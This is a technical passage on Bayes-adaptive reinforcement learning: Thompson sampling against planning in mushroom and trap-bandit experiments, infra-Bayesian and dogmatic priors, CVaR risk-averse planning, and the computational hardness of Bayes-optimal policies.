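The researchers also gave the agents 5 or 15 randomly chosen mushrooms with their labels, without penalty. This raised Thompson sampling's return a great deal, but it remained below BAMCP's in both cases. The labelled examples replace some, but not all, of the experiments that Thompson sampling handles badly. No agent in the experiment averaged a return above 40, whereas perfect knowledge would give 57.

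Thompson sampling did worse when it kept each draw for about 33 steps, as PSRL would, than when it redrew at every step. Guez, Silver and Dayan had expected this, because an agent that keeps its draw responds more slowly to new observations. If a kind of mushroom is edible according to the draw but not in fact, the agent can eat several poisonous ones before it draws again.

They also tried logistic regression, a simpler model that predicts edibility directly from the attributes without sorting mushrooms into kinds. Thompson sampling did worse with this model than with the original one. With logistic regression, neither Thompson sampling nor an optimistic algorithm had a better average return than an agent that ignored every mushroom.

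The difference between planning and Thompson sampling can be much smaller when mistakes do little harm. The 2012 paper includes a nine-state test problem with no negative rewards, in which BAMCP earned a total reward of 387.6 over 1,000 steps. Strens had reported 377 for his version of Thompson sampling, less than 3 per cent lower.

### Was over-optimism the cause?

Guez, Silver and Dayan suspected that Thompson sampling lost because it was too optimistic, but the mushroom results alone cannot establish this. The mushroom data did not come from the process the model assumes, and this mismatch may have hurt one agent more than the other. To remove the mismatch, they ran a second experiment on artificial tasks generated by the model.

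In each task, the agent sees three clues and can pull each of three arms at most once, or move on for a reward of 0. An arm gives a reward of 5, 2, 0, −1 or −10. All five rewards are equally likely at first, so pulling an arm blindly loses 0.8 on average. The agent can gain on average only by recognising kinds of task it has met before. The researchers varied $\alpha$, which controls how many kinds of task there are, and averaged each result over 200 runs.

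BAMCP took risks early on and had a positive return when there were few kinds. As the number of kinds increased, it skipped more tasks and its return fell towards 0. Thompson sampling pulled arms too often in every setting, and did especially badly when there were many kinds.

The extreme case, in which every task is of a new kind, shows why. Nothing the agent learns in one task helps in the next, so it should always move on. Thompson sampling draws a payoff for each arm, and each draw has a 2 in 5 chance of being positive. The probability that at least one of the three is positive is

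$$1 - 0.6^3 = 0.784$$

so the agent pulls an arm in 78 per cent of tasks, although the average result is a loss. This is good evidence for the over-optimism explanation, because the agent's model is correct and only the decision rule is at fault.

BAMCP was more cautious when it had to estimate $\alpha$ than when it was given the value, skipping more tasks but losing only a modest amount of return. It also took more risks at a discount factor of 0.96 than at 0.95, since an agent that discounts future rewards less benefits more from what it learns.

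The researchers found a similar pattern in a simulated oil-drilling problem, where Thompson sampling again skipped too few sites. The agent could skip a site or choose how to prepare the ground and extract the oil or gas. Drilling brought a profit of 1 or a loss of 1.5, so the agent should drill a one-off site only if the chance of profit is above 60 per cent.

### Acting on the best of several draws

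The supplement to the 2014 paper illustrates over-optimism with a single decision. A safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives either a reward of 1 or a loss. As in the locked-door example with one step left, Thompson sampling takes the risky action whenever it draws the favourable hypothesis, however large the possible loss.

Drawing more hypotheses doesn't necessarily help. An algorithm called Best of Sampled Set (BOSS) draws $K$ hypotheses and combines them optimistically, so it takes the risky action if that action is good under at least one of them. When the risky action is bad with probability 0.9, Thompson sampling takes it 10 per cent of the time, while BOSS takes it 41 per cent of the time with 5 draws and 97 per cent with 32. In the 2012 experiments, a variant of BOSS did worse as the number of draws increased, whereas BAMCP improved with more simulations. BAMCP averages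 over its draws, so bad outcomes in some draws still lower its estimate of an action's value when other draws are favourable.

A single decision gives the agent no chance to use what it learns. The supplement therefore also considers a loop of many such decisions, each with its own independent outcome. Once the agent has tried the risky action at one position, it knows the action's outcome there on every later lap. The losses on the first lap can still dominate if the loop is long. With 100 positions and a discount factor of 0.97, the first lap carries 95 per cent of the total weight. Guez, Silver and Dayan stress that this is consistent with PSRL's regret bound, because the bound concerns a different objective, in which discounting does not give early rewards more weight.

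### Losing time in a corridor

Thompson sampling can also do badly when no action is harmful. In another of the 2014 paper's examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, $x$ steps from either end. A single reward is equally likely to be at either end. The Bayes-optimal agent picks a direction and reaches an end after $x$ steps.

A Thompson sampling agent that redraws at every step turns round whenever it draws the other hypothesis. It moves left or right with equal probability, so it needs $x^2$ steps on average to reach an end. For $x = 50$, that is 2,500 steps instead of 50.

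The agent could avoid this by keeping its draw until it reaches an end, but if it started closer to one end, it would still ignore the difference in distance. The supplement places the agent one step from the left end. The Bayes-optimal agent checks that end first because that takes only one step. The Thompson sampling agent sets out for the far end half the time, since each end is equally likely to hold the reward. As the corridor gets longer, the Thompson sampling agent's expected return falls to half the Bayes-optimal value.

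Keeping each draw for longer helps in the corridor but hurts in the mushroom task, so a designer would need to choose how often to redraw for each task separately. BAMCP can replan after every step in both. A Bayes-optimal agent keeps walking in the same direction in the corridor because turning back would lower its expected return, and in the mushroom task it stops eating a kind of mushroom as soon as the evidence makes stopping worthwhile.

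### What poison would do if it were a trap

The artificial tasks remove the objection that the model was wrong for the mushrooms, but only for environments that match the agent's prior. BAMCP's success with the real dataset shows that planning can work despite some error in the model, and the agent can correct that error as it eats more mushrooms. A bad prior can still do harm. In the 2012 paper, BAMCP was tested in an endless grid where some rows and columns contain more rewards than others, and it earned less when the researchers swapped the prior's assumptions about rows and columns.

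In this experiment, the agent can make up for eating a poisonous mushroom by eating three edible ones, so the poison isn't a trap. The agent is also likely to encounter poison early and often, because nearly half the mushrooms are poisonous. The results therefore show that Thompson sampling handles frequent, moderately harmful mistakes badly. They give no direct evidence about rare or permanent ones, and a planner that relies on a limited number of draws might miss a very rare danger.

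If eating a poisonous mushroom ended the run, the agent would need to be more confident that a mushroom was edible before eating it. Suppose the agent expects to earn 30 from later mushrooms, and the current one is a one-off, so eating it teaches nothing useful. Allowing for the extra step that eating takes, the agent should eat if the mushroom has at least a 79 per cent chance of being edible. If poison also ended the run, the agent would lose the 30 as well as the 15, and the threshold would rise to about 91 per cent.

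Thompson sampling would make no such adjustment, as it made none at the locked door. Given a series of unrelated mushrooms, each 90 per cent likely to be edible, it would eat nine in ten of them whether or not poison was fatal. If poison was fatal, the agent would have a 39 per cent chance of surviving after being offered ten. The Bayes-optimal agent would refuse them if it expected to earn 30 later.

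### Current uses

Researchers now apply Bayes-adaptive methods to language models, mostly in settings where a failed attempt wastes only time and computation. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to solve mathematics problems by treating each candidate answer as a hypothesis about the correct one. The training method values each step of reasoning by averaging over the candidates, giving less weight to those that conflict with the rewards observed so far. This should encourage the model to abandon a failing approach and try another. On four benchmarks, the smallest of the three models averaged 60.3 per cent, compared with 58.4 per cent under GRPO, a standard training method, and used up to 50 per cent fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). One of the larger models gained only 0.4 points. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO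 Training* (2026) applies the framework to training itself, with beliefs about how likely the model is to solve each question. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) uses posterior sampling instead, because exact Bayes-adaptive planning is intractable, and replaces the posterior with a written summary of what the agent knows and is still unsure about.

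## The trap bandit experiment: what happens when the prior is wrong

Nearly half of the mushrooms were poisonous, so an agent with a poor model soon ate one and could correct itself. When the danger is rare, an agent can act on a mistaken belief for much longer. In 2026, researchers tested this with a small problem called the trap bandit. They compared two ordinary Bayesian agents with a third that assumes the worst instead of assigning the danger a probability.

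### Two arms and a hidden danger

The bandit has two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know at first which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm occasionally gives −1,000. The 0.3 arm is harmless in both worlds.

Each run appears to have lasted 100 steps, and each pull of the trapped arm appears to have had a 1 per cent chance of disaster. Both numbers are inferred from the published results. In a safe world, an agent that always pulls the 0.3 arm loses 0.4 per step, and its regret levels off at 40, which is 100 steps at that loss. In a risky world, at that chance of disaster, the 0.7 arm is worth $0.7 - 10 = -9.3$ per pull, which is 9.6 less than the other arm. The regrets in risky worlds start at 9.6 and stop at 960, which is 100 times as much.

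The first agent is a greedy Bayesian, the second uses Thompson sampling, and the third is infra-Bayesian. Infra-Bayesianism grew out of a research agenda by Vanessa Kosoy. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that it is meant to handle agents that do not or cannot consider the true environment possible when they start learning.

An infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them. Where it doesn't, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty, it keeps a set of possibilities and judges each action by the worst of them. Suppose one arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism may change both probabilities at every step. The agent pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It keeps pulling that arm even if the first has paid more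 so far, because the mechanism could lower the first arm's probability to 0.3 at any step.

In the trap bandit, all three agents use ordinary probabilities for which arm pays 0.7. Only the infra-Bayesian agent has no probability for the risky world. It chooses

$$a \in \arg\max_a \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[R \mid a],\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{risky}}[R \mid a]\big\}$$

If an arm has probability $m$ of being the 0.7 arm, pulling it is worth $0.3 + 0.4m$ in a safe world and $0.3 - 9.6m$ in a risky one. The risky-world value is always lower, so the agent acts as if the world were certainly risky and prefers the arm that is less likely to be the 0.7 arm.

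### Results

The researchers varied how often the world was risky and how likely the Bayesian agents thought a risky world was. The median is the regret in a typical run, and 95 per cent of runs had a regret no higher than the figure in the last column.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent's prior for "risky" | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144.0 |
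| 99% | 99% | Thompson sampling | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | none | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 99% | 1% | Thompson sampling | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 1% | Thompson sampling | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| 1% | none | Infra-Bayesian | 0.0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |

When the prior is correct and most worlds are risky, the greedy and infra-Bayesian agents get the same results, because a 99 per cent belief in danger leads to the same choices as assuming it. Even these agents sometimes trigger a catastrophe, since they have to pull the arms to find out which one is trapped. If an arm gives a reward on the first pull, it is probably the trapped 0.7 arm, so they switch to the other.

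Thompson sampling pulls the trapped arm about three times in a typical run, compared with once for the greedy agent. Some of those pulls happen because it continues to draw the safe world even after the agent knows which arm is which. The gap in catastrophe rates, 7.5 against 4.0 per cent, could easily be due to chance. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 0.5 per cent, which suggests 200 runs per row, so the gap would be 15 runs against 8.

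When the agents assign the risky world a prior probability of 1 per cent instead of 99, about two runs in three include at least one catastrophe. An agent that pulled the trapped arm at every step would have a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe in 100 steps, so the Bayesian agents do no better than one that ignores the danger. Thompson sampling's random draws hardly help, because at first 99 per cent of them pick a safe world.

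In a risky world, experience moves the agent's belief further from the truth until the first disaster. The trapped arm gives 0 on 29 per cent of pulls in a risky world and 30 per cent in a safe one, so each 0 multiplies the odds that the world is risky by 0.29/0.30. After 100 pulls without a disaster, 30 of which gave 0, the agent's belief in the risky world has fallen from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. The first −1,000 proves that the world is risky, since a safe world can't produce it, and the agent switches to the other arm.

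The regret figures don't show this sequence because the researchers count expected regret, which rises by 9.6 with each pull of the trapped arm whether or not disaster strikes. An agent hit by disaster on its tenth pull stops at 96, while one that is never hit continues to 960, so the highest regrets in the table belong to agents that escaped harm.

### The belief at which the greedy agent changes arms

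Let $r$ be the greedy agent's probability that the world is risky, and $m$ its probability that the left arm is the 0.7 arm. If the two beliefs are independent, the left arm's expected reward exceeds the right arm's by

$$(2m-1)(0.4 - 10r)$$

The second factor changes sign at $r = 0.04$. Below that value, the agent pulls whichever arm seems more likely to pay 0.7, and above it the agent pulls the other arm, no matter how sure it is which arm is which.

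The greedy agent therefore doesn't need an accurate prior. If it had believed that 5 per cent of worlds were risky, it would have chosen the harmless arm almost as reliably as with the true figure of 99. Thompson sampling has no such threshold, so with the same belief it would sample a safe world 19 times in 20 and meet disaster in roughly 60 per cent of risky runs. The researchers tested only 99 and 1 per cent, where the two rules make nearly the same choices, so their table understates the difference between them.

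The threshold also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.4 per cent. The greedy agent would then avoid the trapped arm even with the wrong prior, but Thompson sampling would behave exactly as before.

The infra-Bayesian agent's caution is worthwhile under the same condition. In a safe world, it gives up 0.4 reward per step. In a risky one, it saves 9.6 per step compared with an agent that keeps pulling the trapped arm. The loss and the saving balance when 4 per cent of worlds are risky. In the last rows of the table only 1 per cent are, so on average the Bayesian agents are right to gamble. The infra-Bayesian agent never finds out that its world is safe, because it would have to pull the arm it avoids.

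### How far the experiment goes

None of the three agents plans ahead, so the table contains no Bayes-optimal policy. Such a policy would take into account that the agent can switch arms after a disaster. Suppose the agent knows which arm is which and has 100 steps left. If it pulls the 0.7 arm until the first disaster, it gains 40 in a safe world and loses about 609 on average in a risky one, so it should start if the probability of a risky world is below about 6 per cent. Planning would make the agent slightly bolder than the greedy one. With a prior of 1 per cent it would also pull the trapped arm, so planning does not protect against a wrong prior.

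The disaster is also not a trap in the sense used so far, because the agent can still collect rewards afterwards. But at 0.3 per step, it would need more than 3,300 steps to earn back the 1,000 points, so it can't recover the loss in a 100-step run. Ending the run at the disaster would barely change the agent's decisions, because it would lose at most about 30 more points, the reward it could still have earned from the harmless arm.

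The experiment is a proof of concept with two arms, three possible rewards and a handful of hypotheses. The wrong prior still gave the true hypothesis a 1 per cent probability, whereas infra-Bayesianism is mainly meant for agents whose hypotheses leave out the truth. The infra-Bayesian agent was safe because its designers had already included the risky world in its set of possibilities. In general, such an agent also has an ordinary prior over many hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one, so it can still give a danger too little weight. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the general guarantees proved so far are "pretty weak", though the theory may get closer to the problem.

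### A prior that makes the agent afraid of everything

A prior can also exaggerate danger, and the agent may then never discover the mistake. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this for the Bayes-optimal agent AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Their "dogmatic prior" makes the agent follow an arbitrary rule to avoid the risk of "hell", an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever.

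The construction starts with any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always stay in the first room", and any ordinary prior that covers all computable environments. Let $\xi$ be the average of those environments, weighted by the prior. Leike and Hutter then define a new environment $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ behaves exactly like $\xi$. At the first deviation, it sends the agent to hell. The dogmatic prior mixes the two and gives most of the weight to $\nu$:

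$$\Pr(\nu) = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \Pr(\xi) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so deviating from $\pi$ is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, even if it earns the maximum reward whenever hell is not real. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that deviating leads to hell, so it would stay in a room that gives a reward of 0.02 per step even though the next room might give 1.

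While the agent obeys, evidence can't weaken its fear, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probabilities to every observation and Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. A single deviation would test the belief, but the agent considers that far too dangerous. It therefore loses a little on every step and never learns the truth, whereas the overconfident agent in the trap bandit eventually learned it after losing 1,000.

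*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a second version, in which each environment has a twin. The twin behaves identically while the agent obeys the policy but punishes any deviation, and the prior gives each twin much more weight than the original. The agent can learn a great deal about its surroundings and still expect punishment for deviating just as strongly, because the evidence it gathers while obeying supports each environment and its twin equally.

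A dogmatic prior can also cause failures in simple tasks. In a bandit, it can keep the agent on any arm with a positive average reward. Leike and Hutter also consider an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can hold this agent to a policy that gets one bit in three right, when random guessing would get half. Testing the agent's forecasts wouldn't expose the problem, because a Bayes-optimal agent's estimate of its own policy's expected reward converges to the true value, and the agent is wrong only about actions it never takes.

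This result makes precise Cohen's complaint that Bayes-optimality alone guarantees very little. For any computable policy and any margin, there is a prior under which the Bayes-optimal agent's value is within that margin of the policy's value in every environment. Under some prior, doing nothing is almost the best available policy.

This prior is hard to exclude by a general rule, even though Leike and Hutter call it unnatural. AIXI's prior favours environments that a short program can simulate, so the prior depends on the programming language. One proposal is to accept only languages that a short program can translate to and from a standard one, but the dogmatic language can pass this test. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it needs only seven extra bits to run programs written in the original language. Translation the other way requires a description of the policy, which is short if the policy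 is simple. Someone also has to choose the standard language.

Limiting the hypotheses works better. Leike and Hutter mention the class of ergodic MDPs, in which no mistake permanently cuts the agent off from any state. If the agent also becomes patient enough over time, the Bayes-optimal policy eventually does as well as possible in this class. The prior can't assign any probability to hell, because no environment in the class contains one. Ergodicity is the same kind of assumption that protected Thompson sampling, and it is just as unhelpful when some traps are real.

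Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as one way to do this. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about one draw in a hundred comes from outside the hypothesis that predicts catastrophe, so a Thompson sampling agent will eventually test the rule. But it will also do so when that hypothesis is true. Leike and Hutter make a similar point about an earlier exploring agent, which has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

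### Planning for the worst outcomes

If the designer suspects that the prior understates a danger, the agent can maximise something more cautious than expected return. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, use conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that banking regulators also rely on. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

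$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u(Z)\,du$$

Here $Z$ is the total return, and the value at risk, $\text{VaR}_u(Z)$, is the return that separates the worst fraction $u$ of outcomes from the rest. CVaR equals the expected return at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the worst possible outcome as $\alpha$ approaches 0.

Suppose the locked door has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a trap that pays 0. Opening it is worth 0.9 on average, against 0.5 for staying. At $\alpha = 0.2$, only the worst fifth of outcomes counts. Half of that fifth is the trap and half is the better room, so opening is worth 0.5, the same as staying. At any smaller $\alpha$, the agent stays.

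CVaR also equals an expected value against an adversary. The adversary may change the probabilities of the outcomes to hurt the agent, but may not multiply any of them by more than $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, it can raise the chance of the trap fivefold, from 10 to 50 per cent, which again makes opening worth 0.5.

The measure can therefore protect a planner whose prior is wrong. In the trap bandit, a planner with a prior of 1 per cent and $\alpha = 0.1$ would act as if the risky world might have a probability of 10 per cent. That is above the 6 per cent at which a Bayes-optimal agent would gamble, so the planner would avoid the trapped arm even though its prior was wrong by a factor of 99. But a prior of 1 in 10,000 would rise only to 1 in 1,000, and a prior of zero would stay at zero, so in either case the planner would take the risk.

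Rigter and colleagues prove that in a Bayes-adaptive MDP the adversary can use its budget both to make bad hypotheses more likely and to make bad luck more likely within each hypothesis. The product of the two factors may not exceed $1/\alpha$ for any sequence of events. With a budget of 10, for example, the adversary could make a dangerous world five times as likely and a particular accident in that world twice as likely. The planner therefore guards against both ignorance and chance, whereas Thompson sampling at the locked door guarded only against chance.

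The planner itself extends BAMCP, the simulation method from the mushroom experiment. It treats planning as a game:

1. The agent chooses an action.
2. The adversary changes the probabilities of what happens next, within its remaining budget.
3. The planner samples the next state from the changed probabilities and reduces the budget if the adversary made that state more likely.
4. After many simulated games, the agent takes the action that did best against the adversary.

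The changes the adversary can make depend on the exact probability of each next state, so the planner has to compute the posterior throughout the tree. It can't use root sampling, the shortcut in which BAMCP draws one hypothesis per simulation, so it can't use complex priors.

Rigter and colleagues tested it on two tasks. In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and may stake up to 10 on each of six bets. Under the prior, the average chance of winning is 10 in 11, but the true chance is unknown and may be very low. In a navigation task, a car chooses among types of road with unknown delays and gets 80 for arriving, minus the time taken. The table gives average returns over 2,000 episodes.

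| Planner maximises | Betting: worst 3% | Betting: worst 20% | Betting: all | Driving: worst 3% | Driving: worst 20% | Driving: all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected return (BAMCP) | 0.00 | 17.07 | 59.36 | 5.56 | 21.46 | 50.16 |
| Worst 20% | 0.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 | 18.91 | 27.76 | 38.33 |
| Worst 3% | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 23.51 | 25.41 | 29.56 |

The most cautious planner hardly ever bets. It keeps its 10 units and gives up an average of 49 to avoid losing them. It gives up less in the driving task, where the overall average falls by about 21 while the average of the worst 3 per cent of journeys rises from 5.56 to 23.51. The planner took about three times as long as BAMCP on the driving task.

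One comparison method replaced all the hypotheses with their average and then maximised CVaR. At the 3 per cent level, it lost everything in its worst betting runs. Under the averaged hypothesis, each bet independently has a 10 in 11 chance of winning, so the probability of six losses in a row is 1 in 1.8 million. Under the actual prior it is about 1.9 per cent, because one loss is evidence that the game is unfavourable, which makes further losses likely. An agent that averages its hypotheses at the start will underestimate the risk of disasters that come from being wrong repeatedly for the same reason.

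Rigter and colleagues drew every test environment from the prior that the planner used, so these experiments measure caution rather than robustness to a wrong prior. Readers have to infer from the adversary argument how well the method copes when the prior is wrong.

That argument is sound for measuring the risk of a fixed policy, but extending it to find the best policy introduces a mistake. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the method that Rigter and colleagues had extended to the Bayesian case. CVaR requires the agent to commit to a policy before the adversary responds, but the step-by-step calculation lets the agent choose its action after seeing how much budget the adversary used to reach the current state. The agent would not have this information, so the calculation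 can overestimate how well the agent will do in bad cases, however precisely the computer tracks the budget.

The returns in the table are still valid, since Rigter and colleagues measured them by running the policies, but the method may not find the policy with the best CVaR. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) trace the error to inconsistent assignments of risk between steps. This is a problem for a safety method because the planner may underestimate how bad its worst outcomes are. Godbout and Durand also prove that a single policy that takes the remaining budget as an input can't always be optimal for every starting level of caution, and they recommend training a separate policy for the level the designer wants.

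*Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies the average of the worst regrets under the least favourable prior, but only for tasks that restart. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines posterior sampling with CVaR over the agent's uncertainty about the environment. The agent's estimates start out pessimistic and approach the ordinary expected values as data accumulate. In a class of bandits, the agent's average regret per step goes to zero.

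Risk aversion corrects a prior only when the prior underestimates danger. Suppose the agent's prior gives a harmless door a 30 per cent chance of being a trap. A Bayes-optimal agent would open it, since 0.7 is more than 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the adversary can raise the 30 per cent to certainty, so the risk-averse agent stays in the first room forever. Caution that fades with evidence doesn't help unless someone else, such as a mentor, provides the evidence, because the agent gets none by staying.

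## How hard it is to compute the Bayes-optimal policy

BAMCP and the risk-averse planner built on it are approximations, because exact planning takes too long in all but the smallest problems. An exact planner has to find the best action for every belief the agent might come to hold, and the number of those beliefs grows quickly.

### Counting the beliefs

An MDP with two states and two actions, in which any action can lead to either state, has eight possible transitions. An agent that knows none of their probabilities keeps a count for each. At every step the agent picks one of two actions and arrives in one of two states, so there are $4^n$ possible histories after $n$ steps. Many of them give the same counts, and therefore the same belief.

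| Steps | Possible histories | Different beliefs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 264 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 4,625 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 128,094 |

A planner that merges histories with the same counts saves a lot of work here. The number of beliefs eventually grows as the sixth power of the number of steps, but the exponent depends on the size of the MDP. With five states and two actions, the agent keeps 50 counts, and the exponent is 45 if any state can follow any other. Doubling the length of a long task then multiplies the number of beliefs by about 35 trillion.

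The Bayes-optimal policy can be hard to compute even when the list of hypotheses is short. If the planner rounds each hypothesis's probability to the nearest tenth, there are 11 possible beliefs for two hypotheses, 92,378 for ten and about 20 million for twenty. *Bayes-CPACE* (Lee, Choudhury and colleagues, 2018) attributes the difficulty of exact planning to this growth, which it describes as exponential in the number of candidate MDPs.

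Bandits are an exception. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, point to a method that Gittins published in 1979. The agent gives each arm a score based only on its beliefs about that arm, then pulls the arm with the highest score, so it never has to consider combinations of beliefs about different arms. The method works because an arm stays the same while the agent pulls another one, so it doesn't apply to the locked door.

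### Proofs that the problem is hard

Complexity theorists judge how hard planning is by whether any algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. A large number of beliefs doesn't prove that planning is hard in this sense, because an algorithm might skip most of them.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, such as finding a school timetable without clashes. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for every problem in NP. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard or PSPACE-complete problem has a polynomial-time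 algorithm, although nobody has proved it.

The main result on planning under uncertainty concerns partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state, not the state itself. In 1987 Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether some policy achieves a given expected reward within a given number of steps. Much of the difficulty comes from the agent's memory. According to *how hard is rl* (2018), a related question is only NP-complete (NP-hard, but with solutions that are quick to check) if the agent must react to its latest observation alone, but PSPACE-hard if it may use its whole history.

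Madani, Hanks and Condon showed that no algorithm can exactly solve every POMDP when the number of steps is unlimited. If the task is discounted, a planner can still plan over finitely many steps with only a small error.

An agent in an unknown MDP faces a special kind of POMDP. It sees the physical state, so only the true hypothesis is hidden, and that never changes. Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) proved in *MOMDPs* that this special case is also PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is finite, although it looks easier than the general one. They were working on conserving the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird. Four experts had each supplied a model of how a finch population would respond to four ways of managing threats such as fire and feral cats. The manager can see how the population is doing but doesn't know which expert's model is right.

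Their proof starts from a questioning problem that others had shown to be PSPACE-hard. An investigator has a list of possible truths and a list of questions, and each question gives a random answer compatible with the truth. The investigator must name the truth after a limited number of questions. Chadès and colleagues turn each possible truth into an MDP, with questions as actions and answers as states, so an algorithm that could always plan well for a list of possible MDPs could also find the best line of questioning.

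The theorem applies even when every hypothesis is written out in full, so the difficulty doesn't depend on a short description that encodes an enormous number of hypotheses. But the list of hypotheses in the proof grows with the size of the problem, so the theorem doesn't show that computing the Bayes-optimal policy is hard with only four experts.

In practice, planning was slow even with four models. With two population states and four models, the faster of two exact methods took 107 seconds to plan five steps ahead. With 81 population states and only two models, it planned four steps ahead in 0.6 seconds. An approximate planner also did better on the second problem. Its successive value estimates agreed to within 0.001 after 19 seconds, whereas on the first problem they still differed by 0.055 after half an hour. These are only two problems, but extra models seem to have increased planning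 time more than extra population states did.

### What traps add

The questioning problem has a deadline, and the investigator can't take back a wrong final answer. A trap also makes a mistake permanent, even when the task has no deadline. The following construction, which does not come from a paper, shows that traps alone can make good planning NP-hard, even when every environment is deterministic.

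Start with a formula of propositional logic that consists of $m$ clauses. Each clause lists three conditions on different variables, such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_5$ is true", and at least one of them must hold for the clause to be true. Each clause is one hypothesis, and all are equally likely. The task goes as follows:

1. The agent sets the variables to true or false, one at a time and in a fixed order.
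2. As soon as the clause that represents the true hypothesis becomes true, the agent reaches the goal, which is worth 1.
3. If that clause is still false after the last variable, the agent falls into a trap worth 0.

Each hypothesis is a small deterministic MDP, with one state for each variable plus the goal and the trap. An agent that knew which clause mattered could easily solve the MDP by making any one of that clause's three conditions true.

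An agent that doesn't know has to plan for all the clauses at once. Until it reaches the goal, its only observation after each step is that it has not arrived yet. This gives it no reason to choose between alternative plans along the way, so its whole policy amounts to one assignment of true and false to the variables. Its probability of success is the share of clauses that this assignment makes true, and the Bayes-optimal value is

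$$V^* = \max_{x}\;\frac{\text{number of clauses that } x \text{ makes true}}{m}$$

Computer scientists call this maximisation problem MAX-3SAT. An agent that sets each variable by tossing a coin makes each clause true with probability 7/8, since all three conditions fail only one time in eight. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed share above 7/8 is NP-hard, even when some assignment makes every clause true. Unless NP-hard problems have polynomial-time algorithms, there are therefore cases in which the Bayes-optimal agent is certain to succeed but no polynomial-time agent can be relied on to do noticeably better than coin tosses.

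A simpler argument gives a weaker limit. If some assignment makes the whole formula true, the Bayes-optimal value is 1, and otherwise it is at most $1 - 1/m$. We could therefore use an agent that always came within less than $1/m$ of the Bayes-optimal value to determine whether the formula can be true, which is NP-hard. This limit rules out only errors smaller than one divided by the number of hypotheses, so with a thousand hypotheses it would still allow a fast agent to lose just 0.1 per cent. Håstad's theorem is much stronger because the gap of one eighth doesn't shrink as the number of hypotheses grows.

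The loss can be much larger than an eighth if the trap is also a catastrophe. Suppose the trap is worth $-1{,}000$ and the agent can stay out of the task for a reward of 0.5. Choosing an assignment by tossing coins is now worth about $-124$. With fewer than about 2,000 clauses, the agent should enter only if it has an assignment that makes every clause true. If such an assignment exists, the Bayes-optimal agent finds it and gets 1. A polynomial-time agent can't be relied on to find it, so the most it can guarantee is the 0.5 for staying out. Staying safe therefore loses half the value that the Bayes-optimal agent gets.

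Random transitions can make the problem harder. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that planning in deterministic POMDPs is NP-complete. A prior over deterministic MDPs is a deterministic POMDP with a random starting state, so the clause problem is no harder than that. Each hypothesis produces exactly one history under a given plan, so we can write out all $m$ histories, and a computer can quickly check their average return. When transitions are random, a plan may have to cover more histories than anyone could write out.

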